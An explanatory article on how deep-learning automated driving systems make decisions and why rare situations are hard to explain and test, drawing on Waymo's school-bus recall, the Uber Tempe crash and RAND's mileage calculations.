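# Explaining and predicting what deep-learning driving systems do in rare situations

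## How a learned driving system turns sensor data into motion

An automated driving system is the set of sensors, computers and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a car in place of a person. Most of these systems now depend on deep neural networks. Such a network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, and a training procedure adjusts its constants, called weights, a little at a time until the outputs fit a large collection of examples. The engineering body SAE International grades driving systems from Level 0, where a human does everything, to Level 5, where the car can drive anywhere without one (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving*, 2021). At Level 2 the car can steer and brake, but a driver has to watch and remains responsible. At Level 4 nobody has to watch, so long as the car stays inside its operational design domain,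 which is the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which its developer intends it.

### One decision, two designs

Suppose a car approaches a crossing at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) while a pedestrian on the right-hand pavement walks towards the kerb. The car should slow down.

In a modular system, separate parts for perception, prediction, planning and control exchange outputs that a person can read. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the usual order. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with a laser) supply raw data, and a localization step finds the car's position on a map. Perception turns the data into a description of the scene, with entries such as "pedestrian, 25 metres ahead, 2 metres right of the lane, moving left at 1.4 metres per second". Prediction estimates how the scene will change over the next few seconds,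 and might give a 70% chance that the pedestrian will be in the lane when the car gets there. The planner then chooses a trajectory, a sequence of future positions and speeds, such as staying in the lane while slowing from 10 to 4 metres per second over three seconds. Control converts the trajectory into brake pressure and steering angle. The figures in this example are invented, but real modular systems produce these kinds of output.

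These intermediate outputs help engineers find the fault when the car fails to slow for a pedestrian. If she is missing from the list of detected objects, perception failed; if she is on the list but the forecast leaves her standing on the pavement, prediction failed. In *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) count this traceability as the design's main advantage, but note that early errors carry into later stages and grow. The interfaces also lose information. A pedestrian staring at her phone poses a different risk from one who has looked at the car, but an entry containing only position and speed doesn't record that difference.

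An end-to-end model is a network trained as a whole to map sensor data to a trajectory or to control commands. It takes in images of the pedestrian, processes them through many layers as arrays of numbers, and outputs a trajectory. In the strictest version, a person can read only the images and the trajectory, not the arrays in between. Early systems output only a steering angle. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), the field moved to trajectories because software can check a trajectory for collisions or for leaving the road before the car follows it, whereas the effect of a steering command depends on what the car is already doing.

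Few current designs are that strict. Guan and colleagues point out that many networks labelled end-to-end still compute objects, lanes or maps of occupied space along the way, and that the label now refers to the joint training. They also note that developers may use object detection only as an extra task during training and then drop it, or may keep it as an output of the deployed system, where people can inspect it. Even if the deployed system draws a box around a pedestrian, which proves that the network held the information, the trajectory may not have depended on it.

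Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses a design between the two. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the whole model is trained end to end, but it also outputs objects, their attributes and elements of the road layout, and a separate onboard layer verifies the trajectories. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that this layer tests plans against physical limits and traffic law, and that it is itself "AI-based", so it does not consist only of rules that a person could read. In an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software warned of the risks in competitors' single end-to-end systems. He has a commercial interest in the point, but independent researchers also describe the difficulty of tracing a fault through a jointly trained network.

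Nebot and Berrio Perez report that Tesla instead replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with one network in 2024, in version 12 of the software it sells as Full Self-Driving. In version 15, a generative model draws the driver display, replacing the earlier "explicit model signals", according to the notes reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). The resulting picture may be very realistic, but a driver cannot tell from it which cues the system used to plan its motion.

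Both kinds of system carry the public in the United States in late 2026. Waymo runs driverless taxis in 15 markets and has reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Its fleet had about 4,000 cars in the autumn, according to UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027*. Tesla's taxis operate in parts of six metropolitan areas, mostly on slower roads, and had covered nearly 2 million miles without driver supervision by the end of September, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*. Waymo claims more than 200 million driverless miles. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla's taxis still carry a safety driver, as California requires. Tesla's two-seater without pedals or a steering wheel takes passengers in Austin and, since 19 November, in Dallas, according to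 Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). Cars owned by Tesla's customers remain supervised systems, in which the driver must be ready to take over at any moment. Nebot and Berrio Perez list Rivian and a partnership of Mercedes-Benz and Nvidia among the companies planning similar products.

### Learning from recordings

A planner that developers train instead of writing is also called a driving policy, and the usual way to train one is imitation learning: the network learns to reproduce recorded human driving. Cars record what their sensors registered and where the human driver went next. In the simplest form, behaviour cloning, training searches for the weights θ that make this quantity small:

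L(θ) = (1/N) · Σᵢ ‖f(oᵢ; θ) − τᵢ‖²

Here oᵢ is the sensor data at recorded moment i, τᵢ is the trajectory the human then drove, f(oᵢ; θ) is the trajectory the network outputs, and N is the number of recorded moments. L is the average squared distance between the two trajectories.

Rare scenes are a problem partly because they count for so little in that average. If one recording in a million contains a certain kind of scene, the scene contributes about a millionth of the sum, so the network can get it badly wrong with almost no effect on the average. Nebot and Berrio Perez add that people react inconsistently in unusual situations, so the few examples may show conflicting reactions.

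Squared distance causes a second difficulty, in ordinary scenes. Suppose half the recorded drivers braked for a pedestrian like the one in our example and the other half sped up to clear the crossing before she reached it. The trajectory with the smallest average squared distance from theirs holds a steady speed, which none of the drivers did. A learned planner can also drift. The recordings show the situations that human drivers got into, so once the planner strays a little from the paths they took, it meets situations the recordings hardly contain, makes more errors, and strays further. Guan and colleagues describe one remedy used in ChauffeurNet, a 2019 planner. Its developers added artificially disturbed situations to the training data so that the network had examples of recovery to copy.

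Developers now often add a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the network drives in simulation and learns from a numerical reward for safe, smooth driving instead of human examples. Nebot and Berrio Perez expect this stage to help networks outperform humans in rare scenes. It may well help, but they acknowledge that the gains depend on how well developers design the reward and how closely the simulator resembles the road. Waymo also trains on its own cars' driving. An automated critic flags poor behaviour, and other software generates a better alternative for the planner to learn from.

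### Choosing among candidates

Many current planners get around the averaging problem by drawing up a set of candidate trajectories, giving each a score, and taking the best. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SparseDriveV2*, write the rule as

τ* = arg max s(τ, o), over all τ in T

where T is the set of candidates, o the sensor data, s(τ, o) the score a trained network assigns to candidate τ in that scene, and τ* the trajectory the car follows. The score can stand for closeness to what a human would do, for safety, for obedience to traffic rules, or for a mixture.

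Some planners use the same list of candidates in every scene, made by grouping recorded human trajectories into several thousand typical ones. When Sun and colleagues lengthened an existing planner's list from 1,024 entries to 16,384, its score on a benchmark of recorded driving improved from 85.02 to 87.35, but doubling the list again exceeded their graphics card's memory. Their own planner combines 1,024 paths with 256 speed profiles, which makes 262,144 trajectories. It discards most of the paths and profiles before it scores any combination in detail. Other planners generate new candidates for each scene. *PlanWAM* (2026) describes one with 64 candidates of eight positions each, and *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) attaches new scorers to two finished planners that propose 20 and 8 candidates. Training such a scorer took about 50 minutes on one graphics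 card and did not alter the planner, so a developer can change which trajectory is chosen without retraining the network that proposes them.

The planner in *NTR* (2026) predicts six sub-scores for each candidate and combines them to rank the candidates. A simpler version with three invented sub-scores is enough for the pedestrian example. Each candidate's score is the estimated chance of no collision multiplied by the average of progress and comfort.

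| Candidate | No collision | Progress | Comfort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.40 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Slow to 4 m/s | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.71 |
| Emergency stop | 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.25 |

The car slows. If the pedestrian were carrying a large sheet of cardboard that hid most of her body, a sight almost absent from the training data, the scorer's no-collision estimate for keeping speed might rise from 0.40 to 0.90. The system would then choose that candidate, with a score of 0.90, over the right trajectory, which would still be on the list with the same score as before. An engineer with the table could see which number was wrong, but not why it was 0.90.

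These are research planners, and manufacturers disclose much less about theirs. Elon Musk's account of FSD version 15, quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla's Unsupervised FSD future likely to bring Starlink to every model*, is only a couple of sentences long. It describes a large model that generates synthetic training data and a much smaller one in the car.

### Why the weights do not read as rules

A hand-written planner contains explicit rules, such as one that makes the car brake if a pedestrian is within a set distance, and an engineer can find, read and change them. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar et al., 2024) contrasts symbolic rules like these with a network's millions of learned parameters, which transform input into output without stating any steps of reasoning.

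Networks are hard to interpret because of both their size and the way their units represent information. A unit, the basic element of a network, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes on the total if it is above zero. Nothing in training ties a unit to one meaning. The same unit may respond to legs, fence posts and the edge of a shadow, while "pedestrian" is spread over hundreds of units that also respond to other things. A single weight therefore reveals little on its own. Researchers have built tools to separate these overlapping meanings, including sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a few active features from a long list.

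Developers choose the data, the quantity to minimise and the shape of the network, and the system's behaviour follows from those choices. There are no written instructions behind the weights that a developer could consult. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel note that training twice on the same data can yield different results. To correct a fault, a developer usually changes the examples or the reward, trains again, and tests whether the fault has gone and whether a new one has appeared.

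Training also reinforces whatever works on the recordings, including shortcuts, which are cues that predict the right answer in the training data without being the reason for it. The car's own speed is a well-known example. In recorded driving, a car that has begun to brake for a pedestrian mostly keeps braking, so a network can match the human's next few seconds of driving from the car's speed alone. Guan and colleagues cite work that found models could do well on a common type of test by relying heavily on such signals.

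This type of test, called an open-loop test, compares the planned trajectory with a recording, and the plan doesn't affect what happens next. A system that relies on the speedometer shortcut passes it. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change the scene it must handle next. If the car does not begin to brake, its speed does not drop, so the shortcut does not trigger braking and the car reaches the crossing at 10 metres per second. Closed-loop tests are therefore better evidence about behaviour, but most run in simulators, where a simulated pedestrian may look or react differently from a real one.

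### Rare scenes and the questions people ask

An edge case is a situation that is rare in driving and in the training data and that may call for unusual behaviour. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire. Even if the lane beside it is clear enough to drive through, the sensible response is to turn around or take another route. An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those the network was trained on. The two often coincide, but an unfamiliar style of road paint can be out of distribution without requiring unusual behaviour. When a police officer waves traffic through a red light, the car must respond unusually even though each part of the scene may be familiar. Both edge cases and out-of-distribution inputs can occur well inside the operational design domain, because it specifies roads and weather and cannot list everything a car might encounter.

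When a car does something odd in such a scene, people ask questions that sound alike and need different evidence.

Crash investigators and insurers start by asking what the system did. They can find out from its logs, if the company has kept them and will share them. The logs contain the speeds, the brake commands and perhaps the candidate trajectories with their scores.

A log is not enough to explain why the car acted as it did, because the explanation has to name a cause. Suppose the car slows near a pedestrian and its screen reads "slowing for pedestrian", but the network was responding to the brake lights of the car in front. The message is plausible but not faithful, because a faithful explanation names what actually caused the model's output. An engineer could test the message by erasing the pedestrian from the images, leaving the brake lights in, and checking whether the car still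 slows. Engineers ask why the car acted as it did so they know what to repair. Passengers mostly want to know whether to trust the car, and investigators and regulators ask because the answer bears on who is responsible.

Safety drivers, engineers and regulators all need to predict what the system will do in a scene it has not been shown before. A safety driver has a second or two to do this. An engineer has to do it before each release, and a regulator before giving approval, often based on a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Knowing that the brake lights caused the slowing on Tuesday helps with prediction because it suggests a test at a crossing with no car in front. But it does not show how the network will respond to a pedestrian behind a sheet of cardboard.

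## Robotaxis that passed stopped school buses, 2025–2026

A stopped school bus is an easy edge case to foresee. Drivers in the United States have to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, and Waymo designed its robotaxis to yield to one. Yet during the 2025–26 school year, cameras mounted on school buses in Austin, Texas, repeatedly recorded Waymo's driverless cars passing stopped buses. Two federal agencies opened investigations. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and oversees recalls. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and makes recommendations that it cannot enforce.

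NHTSA's first inquiry followed an event in Atlanta, Georgia, on 22 September 2025. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the taxi came out of a side street facing the right side of a stopped bus. It stopped, turned briefly right to avoid the bus's front corner, then turned left across the front of the bus, near the children who were getting off. It passed the crossing arm, a bar that swings out from the front bumper to keep children out of the bus driver's blind spot, and then the stop arm on the bus's left side. Waymo's explanation, reported in *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin* (2025), was that the bus's lights and stop sign were out of the car's view. This is plausible for the stop arm, which was on the far side of the bus.

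NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October, covering an estimated 2,000 cars. The agency had one incident on file, from a media report, but thought similar incidents had very likely already happened because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

### A duty that changes with the road

To respond correctly to a stopped school bus, a driver has to recognise the bus, notice whether its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out, and know what the law requires on that road. Every state requires traffic in both directions to stop on a two-lane road without a median, but the states differ on four-lane roads and roads with medians (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). A driver who sees a bus with its lights flashing on the far side of a wide road may therefore have to stop in some states but not in others.

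Texas law requires a driver who stops for a school bus to remain stopped while its signals are on. In School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026), Austin's school transport director complained that Waymo's cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, pausing and then continuing, and that some did not pause at all.

Human drivers often pass stopped school buses illegally, so their behavior is a poor guide to the rule. Blad cites a survey-based estimate of 42 million illegal passes a year in the United States. In the Austin district, the figure is a little over 7,000 a year, down from 10,000 to 12,000 before it put cameras on its 519 buses in 2024. If a planner learned by imitating unfiltered recordings, its training examples would include some of these passes. No public source shows how many school bus scenes Waymo used in training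 or how the drivers in them behaved.

### The August release and the November fix

The Austin school district's cameras recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars between 19 August 2025, the first day of school, and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* (2025). Blad reports that Atlanta's schools counted nine between May 2025 and January 2026.

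Waymo gave its account of the cause in a filing of 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. On 20 August Waymo released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do, and it deployed that release broadly in mid-September. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path.

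In the cases Waymo describes, the cars had detected the bus and were stopping or had stopped. The fault occurred because a change to the predictor triggered an older feature of the planner when the car should have stayed still. Engineers who tested the new predictor and the older feature separately might well have found nothing wrong with either.

Waymo did not describe the old or new prediction method, or state whether a neural network makes these predictions. It also did not publish what the cars had predicted about the buses, or how its engineers established that the predictions caused the cars to drive as they did. Waymo left the form's field for the cause blank and put its explanation under the description of the defect. Its description of the remedy is just as brief. The updated software no longer prioritizes getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus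 with its signals on. This changes how the car acts on a wrong prediction, but it is unclear whether the predictions themselves improved.

Waymo's engineers found the behaviour in October while analysing a rise in such events. On 30 October a safety committee decided to issue an urgent update outside the normal release schedule, and the company installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, all from 25 September to 14 November, so at least seven of the 19 violations in Austin are not among them. Some of the others may date from the weeks before the August release was widely on the road, in which case the new prediction method cannot have caused them.

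On 5 November Waymo wrote to the Austin school district that updates were in place. The district's lawyer replied on 20 November, in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), that five of the 19 violations had occurred since that letter. In one of them, a car drove past a bus just after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. Waymo was still installing the updates until 17 November, so the cars in these five violations may have been running the old software. The violations are therefore weak evidence that the updates failed, and better evidence that Waymo reassured the district too early.

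Four days later, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had suspended service during those hours, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles but kept its cars on the road during school hours. All the recalled vehicles had received the update three weeks before the filing, so none had to go to a workshop.

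Violations continued after the remedy date. The district's police chief cited one on 1 December in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* (2025). Early that month the district lent Waymo seven buses of different makes and a car park, and Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour test. The transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed. A four-hour test can expose a fault that appears every time, but proving that an occasional fault has been fixed takes far more encounters without a violation. On 19 December a Waymo car drove through the opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus. By mid-January the district's count of violations had reached 24.

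According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo claimed that the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Its chief safety officer repeated the comparison in January, adding that the cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week across the country and that none of the incidents in question had involved a collision. The claim may be true, but outsiders cannot check it without knowing how many stopped buses Waymo's cars met and how many they passed, along with the same two figures for human drivers on similar roads. Austin's 7,000 passes a year come from a very large number of drivers, and nobody has published how often those drivers met a stopped bus and waited.

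### East Oltorf Street, 12 January 2026

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary NTSB report, describes one of the January violations in much more detail than is public for the others. It happened at about 7:55 a.m., in daylight and clear weather, on East Oltorf Street in Austin. The road has two lanes in each direction, a left-turn lane and no divider. A westbound bus had stopped in the right lane to pick up students, with its red lights strobing and two stop arms extended.

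An empty Waymo taxi coming the other way, in the left of the two eastbound through lanes, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The taxi's software sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan, whose job was to advise driverless cars. A fourth car went by in the other eastbound lane. The worker answered "No", and the taxi then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, followed by the car behind it. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, including the taxi, and there was no crash.

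An engineer who examined only the driving network could easily get this event wrong. If she had the camera images, the weights and the trajectory, but not the car's exchange with the person in Michigan, she might conclude that the network had failed to register the stop arms or had copied the cars driving past. Both explanations are plausible, but they leave out the wrong answer that the car received just before it moved. She could test how much that answer mattered by replaying the scene with "Yes" as the answer and checking whether the car stayed where it was. Neither Waymo nor the NTSB has published such a test.

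The worker's mistake also leaves part of the incident unexplained. The NTSB does not say why the software needed the worker's answer about a bus with strobing lights in broad daylight, what images the worker had, how long the worker looked at them, or whether the software checks a remote answer against its own sensor data. The four cars that had already passed may have influenced the worker. As of March 2026, the NTSB had not determined a probable cause.

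On a bus's side camera, this event looks the same as the defect that Waymo had recalled, because in both cases a taxi stops, waits and drives on too soon. But the recalled software drove on because it calculated that the car was blocking someone, while on East Oltorf Street the last known step before the car moved was a person's answer. Changing how the planner ranks blocking a vehicle against waiting for a bus would not correct that answer. On 3 December, in the first item of *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA had asked Waymo for the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses, and for the criteria by which the software or a remote worker decides that a car may proceed. Remote assistance across the industry has since become the subject of a Senate investigation, according to School Bus Fleet.

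### The recall query of November 2026

The NTSB began investigating another Austin incident, from 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026). On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked. The agency wrote that most of the incidents identified in its first inquiry happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the remedy. The query will assess the remedy and look for the causes of the later incidents. It covers 2,895 vehicles, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times.

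Neither the opening of a query nor the fact that a majority of the incidents came after the fix shows that the fix failed. The faulty release was in broad use for about two months before the fix, and the period after the fix was several times longer, so more incidents could have happened in that period even if each encounter had become safer. Judging whether encounters became safer would require the number of incidents and encounters in each period. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a post on a little-known blog whose writers read the opening document, reports that NHTSA marked the total number of incidents as confidential.

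Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements to vehicle behaviour around school buses" and had received no citations since March 2026. If so, that is a considerable change for Austin, where cameras on every bus had caught a Waymo car passing illegally about one and a half times a week the previous autumn. But a citation requires a camera or a police officer, and some illegal passes go uncited. In the first event in Waymo's own chronology of the defect, a car slowed to 5 miles per hour (8 km/h) for a bus, then continued, and received no citation. The months since March also include the summer holidays. Waymo has not published what it changed, which could be the driving software, the instructions to remote workers, or both.

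### What investigators could read after the Tempe crash

An older investigation had far more of the software's intermediate steps to work with. On the night of 18 March 2018 a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car ran a modular system, and its logs recorded what perception had classified her as and where prediction expected her to go. In its final report, in 2019, the NTSB set these out step by step:

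| Seconds before impact | Class assigned to her | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
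| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected her more than five seconds before the impact. Investigators found one of the faults from the pattern in the last two columns. Whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her recorded positions. Without them it could not tell that she was moving, so it treated her as stationary. When the classification stayed the same for a moment, the software assumed that she was travelling along the neighbouring lane, as a vehicle or cyclist would. It did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It placed her squarely in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the impact, and Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action to avoid braking for false alarms.

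Each of these faults suggested a repair: keep the recorded positions when the class changes, allow for people crossing anywhere, and remove the delay. The logs recorded only the perception system's outputs, so they could not be used to explain why the classification kept changing. They were also not enough to explain the death. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone, and it also faulted Uber's weak oversight of its drivers. As on East Oltorf Street, an account of the software alone would have left out a person who played a decisive part.

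Had a strict end-to-end model been driving in Tempe, the investigators would have had the sensor recordings, the trajectories the network produced, and the car's speed and braking. They could have established that the planned trajectory kept running into Herzberg's path. There would have been no list of classes, though, and no predicted movement to compare with her real one, so the discarded positions could not have come to light in this way. (A network of that kind might not have had that particular fault, but it could have had another that left no readable trace.)

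The investigators would have had to experiment instead. For example, they could have erased the bicycle from the recorded images, or moved Herzberg to a marked crosswalk, and run the network again. They would have needed the exact weights the car used that night, which only the company could preserve and hand over. They would also have needed altered images realistic enough for the network to respond to them as it would to images of a real street.

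In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for video of each incident, synchronised with the car's planned paths and the predicted trajectories of surrounding road users, and a brief explanation of the decision. If the video did not make the behaviour fully interpretable, Waymo was to add views of anything else in perception or planning that had influenced it. The request presupposes a system with intermediate outputs, and Waymo's design produces at least some of them. A strict end-to-end model predicts no separate trajectories for other road users, so its developer could supply the planned path but would have to reconstruct the rest with a second tool and show that the reconstruction was faithful. The words exchanged between the car and the worker in Michigan would remain readable under either design.

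## How much testing would be enough: a calculation

Every repair, including Waymo's school bus fix of November 2025, raises the question of how many uneventful encounters would show that the fault has gone. The calculation is short, and its best-known use is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research organisation RAND. In it, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers.

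### The bound for a clean record

Call one mile of driving a trial, and let p be the chance of a failure in any one trial. If p is the same every time and the trials do not influence one another, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A dangerous car can have a clean record by luck, but the longer the record, the less likely that becomes. Statisticians usually reject any value of p that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The borderline value satisfies

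(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. The right-hand side is about −3, and for a very small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np is about 3, or

p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. The 95% means that a car with a higher failure rate would pass the test less than one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this particular car is safe.

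In 2013, American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Putting p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ into the formula gives about 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour (40 km/h), which would take 12.5 years. They also give a formula for tests in which failures occur, and with it the requirement rises quickly:

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
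|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |

Stronger claims require far more driving. Estimating a fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take 11 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone before selling the technology to the public.

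### What 271 million miles have settled

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to the company's *Safety Impact* page. Earlier in the year, Waymo gave its pace as over 4 million miles a week. At that rate, the fleet would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months, but 11 billion would take more than 50 years. RAND's formulas still hold, although the 100-car fleet it assumed is out of date. Waymo collected most of this evidence while running a public taxi service, so that evidence could not have informed the decision to start the service.

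At least one person died in a crash during these miles. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell, and an oncoming car then struck and killed him, according to a local news report, *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026). Crash statistics generally count such a death regardless of fault. Waymo says it does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

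Injury crashes are common enough to compare with those of human drivers. Waymo's researchers have published two such comparisons in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers would have had, and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. Waymo's summary of the results gives 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, 92% fewer with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists.

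Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars also led to 88% fewer insurance claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The differences were nearly as large relative to people driving recent car models with modern driver assistance.

The most useful check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), because its researchers do not work for Waymo. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read each of the companies' crash narratives and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas. The judgements are subjective, but the researchers counted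 every "maybe" against the cars.

Sixty-four crashes are too few to judge the rarer types. One involved a pedestrian and three involved cyclists, and the cyclist rate could be anything from about 60% below the human rate to more than three times as high. There were no fatal crashes, but human drivers would have averaged about 1.1 over the same distance, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having none.

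The measured improvement also depends on the human benchmark. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to have more crashes. Both choices are defensible, and Waymo's cars do better by about 90% on Waymo's benchmark and 76% on Teoh and colleagues'. For deaths, the choice of benchmark could change the conclusion. On the city streets Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. With that benchmark, the bound falls to 136 million miles if there is no fatal crash, or 215 million if there is one.

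The bound also holds only "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human driving, as Thomas (2016) noted in a mailing-list reply about RAND's figures, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* Waymo's comparisons leave out freeways, and the cities in them get little snow. Other companies publish few or no mileage figures, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types instead, which covers every company but cannot show how often any of them crashes. The school bus violations caused no collisions, so none of these comparisons include them.

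### A fix for one rare behaviour

The same bound applies to testing a repair, counting encounters instead of miles. To show that its cars now mishandle a certain scene less than once in 100,000 encounters (p = 0.00001), a developer needs about 300,000 encounters without a failure (n). A fleet that meets 3,000 such scenes a week (an assumed figure) would take 100 weeks. One failure raises the requirement to about 474,000 encounters, or 158 weeks. After 30 weeks without a failure, the developer could claim only that the failure rate is below 1 in 30,000.

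At 3,000 encounters a week, a target of 1 failure in 100,000 allows a failure about every eight months. If each failure puts a child at risk, many people would want a stricter target, which would lengthen the waiting time in proportion.

The test encounters must also resemble future ones. A fault that appears only when a bus stops on the far side of a wide road at dawn might affect 1 encounter in 200,000 in a city of narrow streets. The same software could fail 50 times as often in a city where most buses run along wide roads. Even an accurate record of no failures in the first city would be a poor guide to how the software would perform in the second.

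### What a software update does to the count

A developer will probably release new software many times in 100 weeks. The bound assumes that p stays the same, but a release can change it, so on a strict reading the count restarts with each release. With a release every six weeks, the fleet in the example would collect 18,000 of the 300,000 encounters needed before the version changed. That would be enough to show only that the failure rate is below 1 in 6,000.

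Few engineers would discard the earlier record entirely, and they have a good argument. If the update changes only how firmly the car brakes, its record of detecting buses still stands. Engineers can test this by running the new software on recordings of old encounters. Wherever the outputs are identical to those of the old version, the old result should carry over. One rough way to express this is to give the old encounters a weight w between 0 and 1:

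p ≈ 3/(n_new + w · n_old)

With 18,000 new encounters, 300,000 old ones and a weight of 0.5, the bound is 1 in 56,000. That is much lower than 1 in 6,000, but it depends on the weight, which someone has to choose because the formula doesn't determine it. When a fleet moves into new operating conditions, insurers must similarly decide how much to rely on its past claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* approaches this decision using credibility theory, the actuaries' method for giving partial weight to limited experience.

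The weight should depend on how well the developer can limit what the change affects. In a modular system, an engineer can leave perception untouched and show that its outputs are the same as before. Even then, the change can have effects elsewhere, as Waymo's August 2025 release did. Retraining an end-to-end model can change every parameter in the network, so training it to drive better around school buses may also alter how it responds to roadworks. Developers can limit this by freezing most of the network and retraining only one part, such as the scorer.

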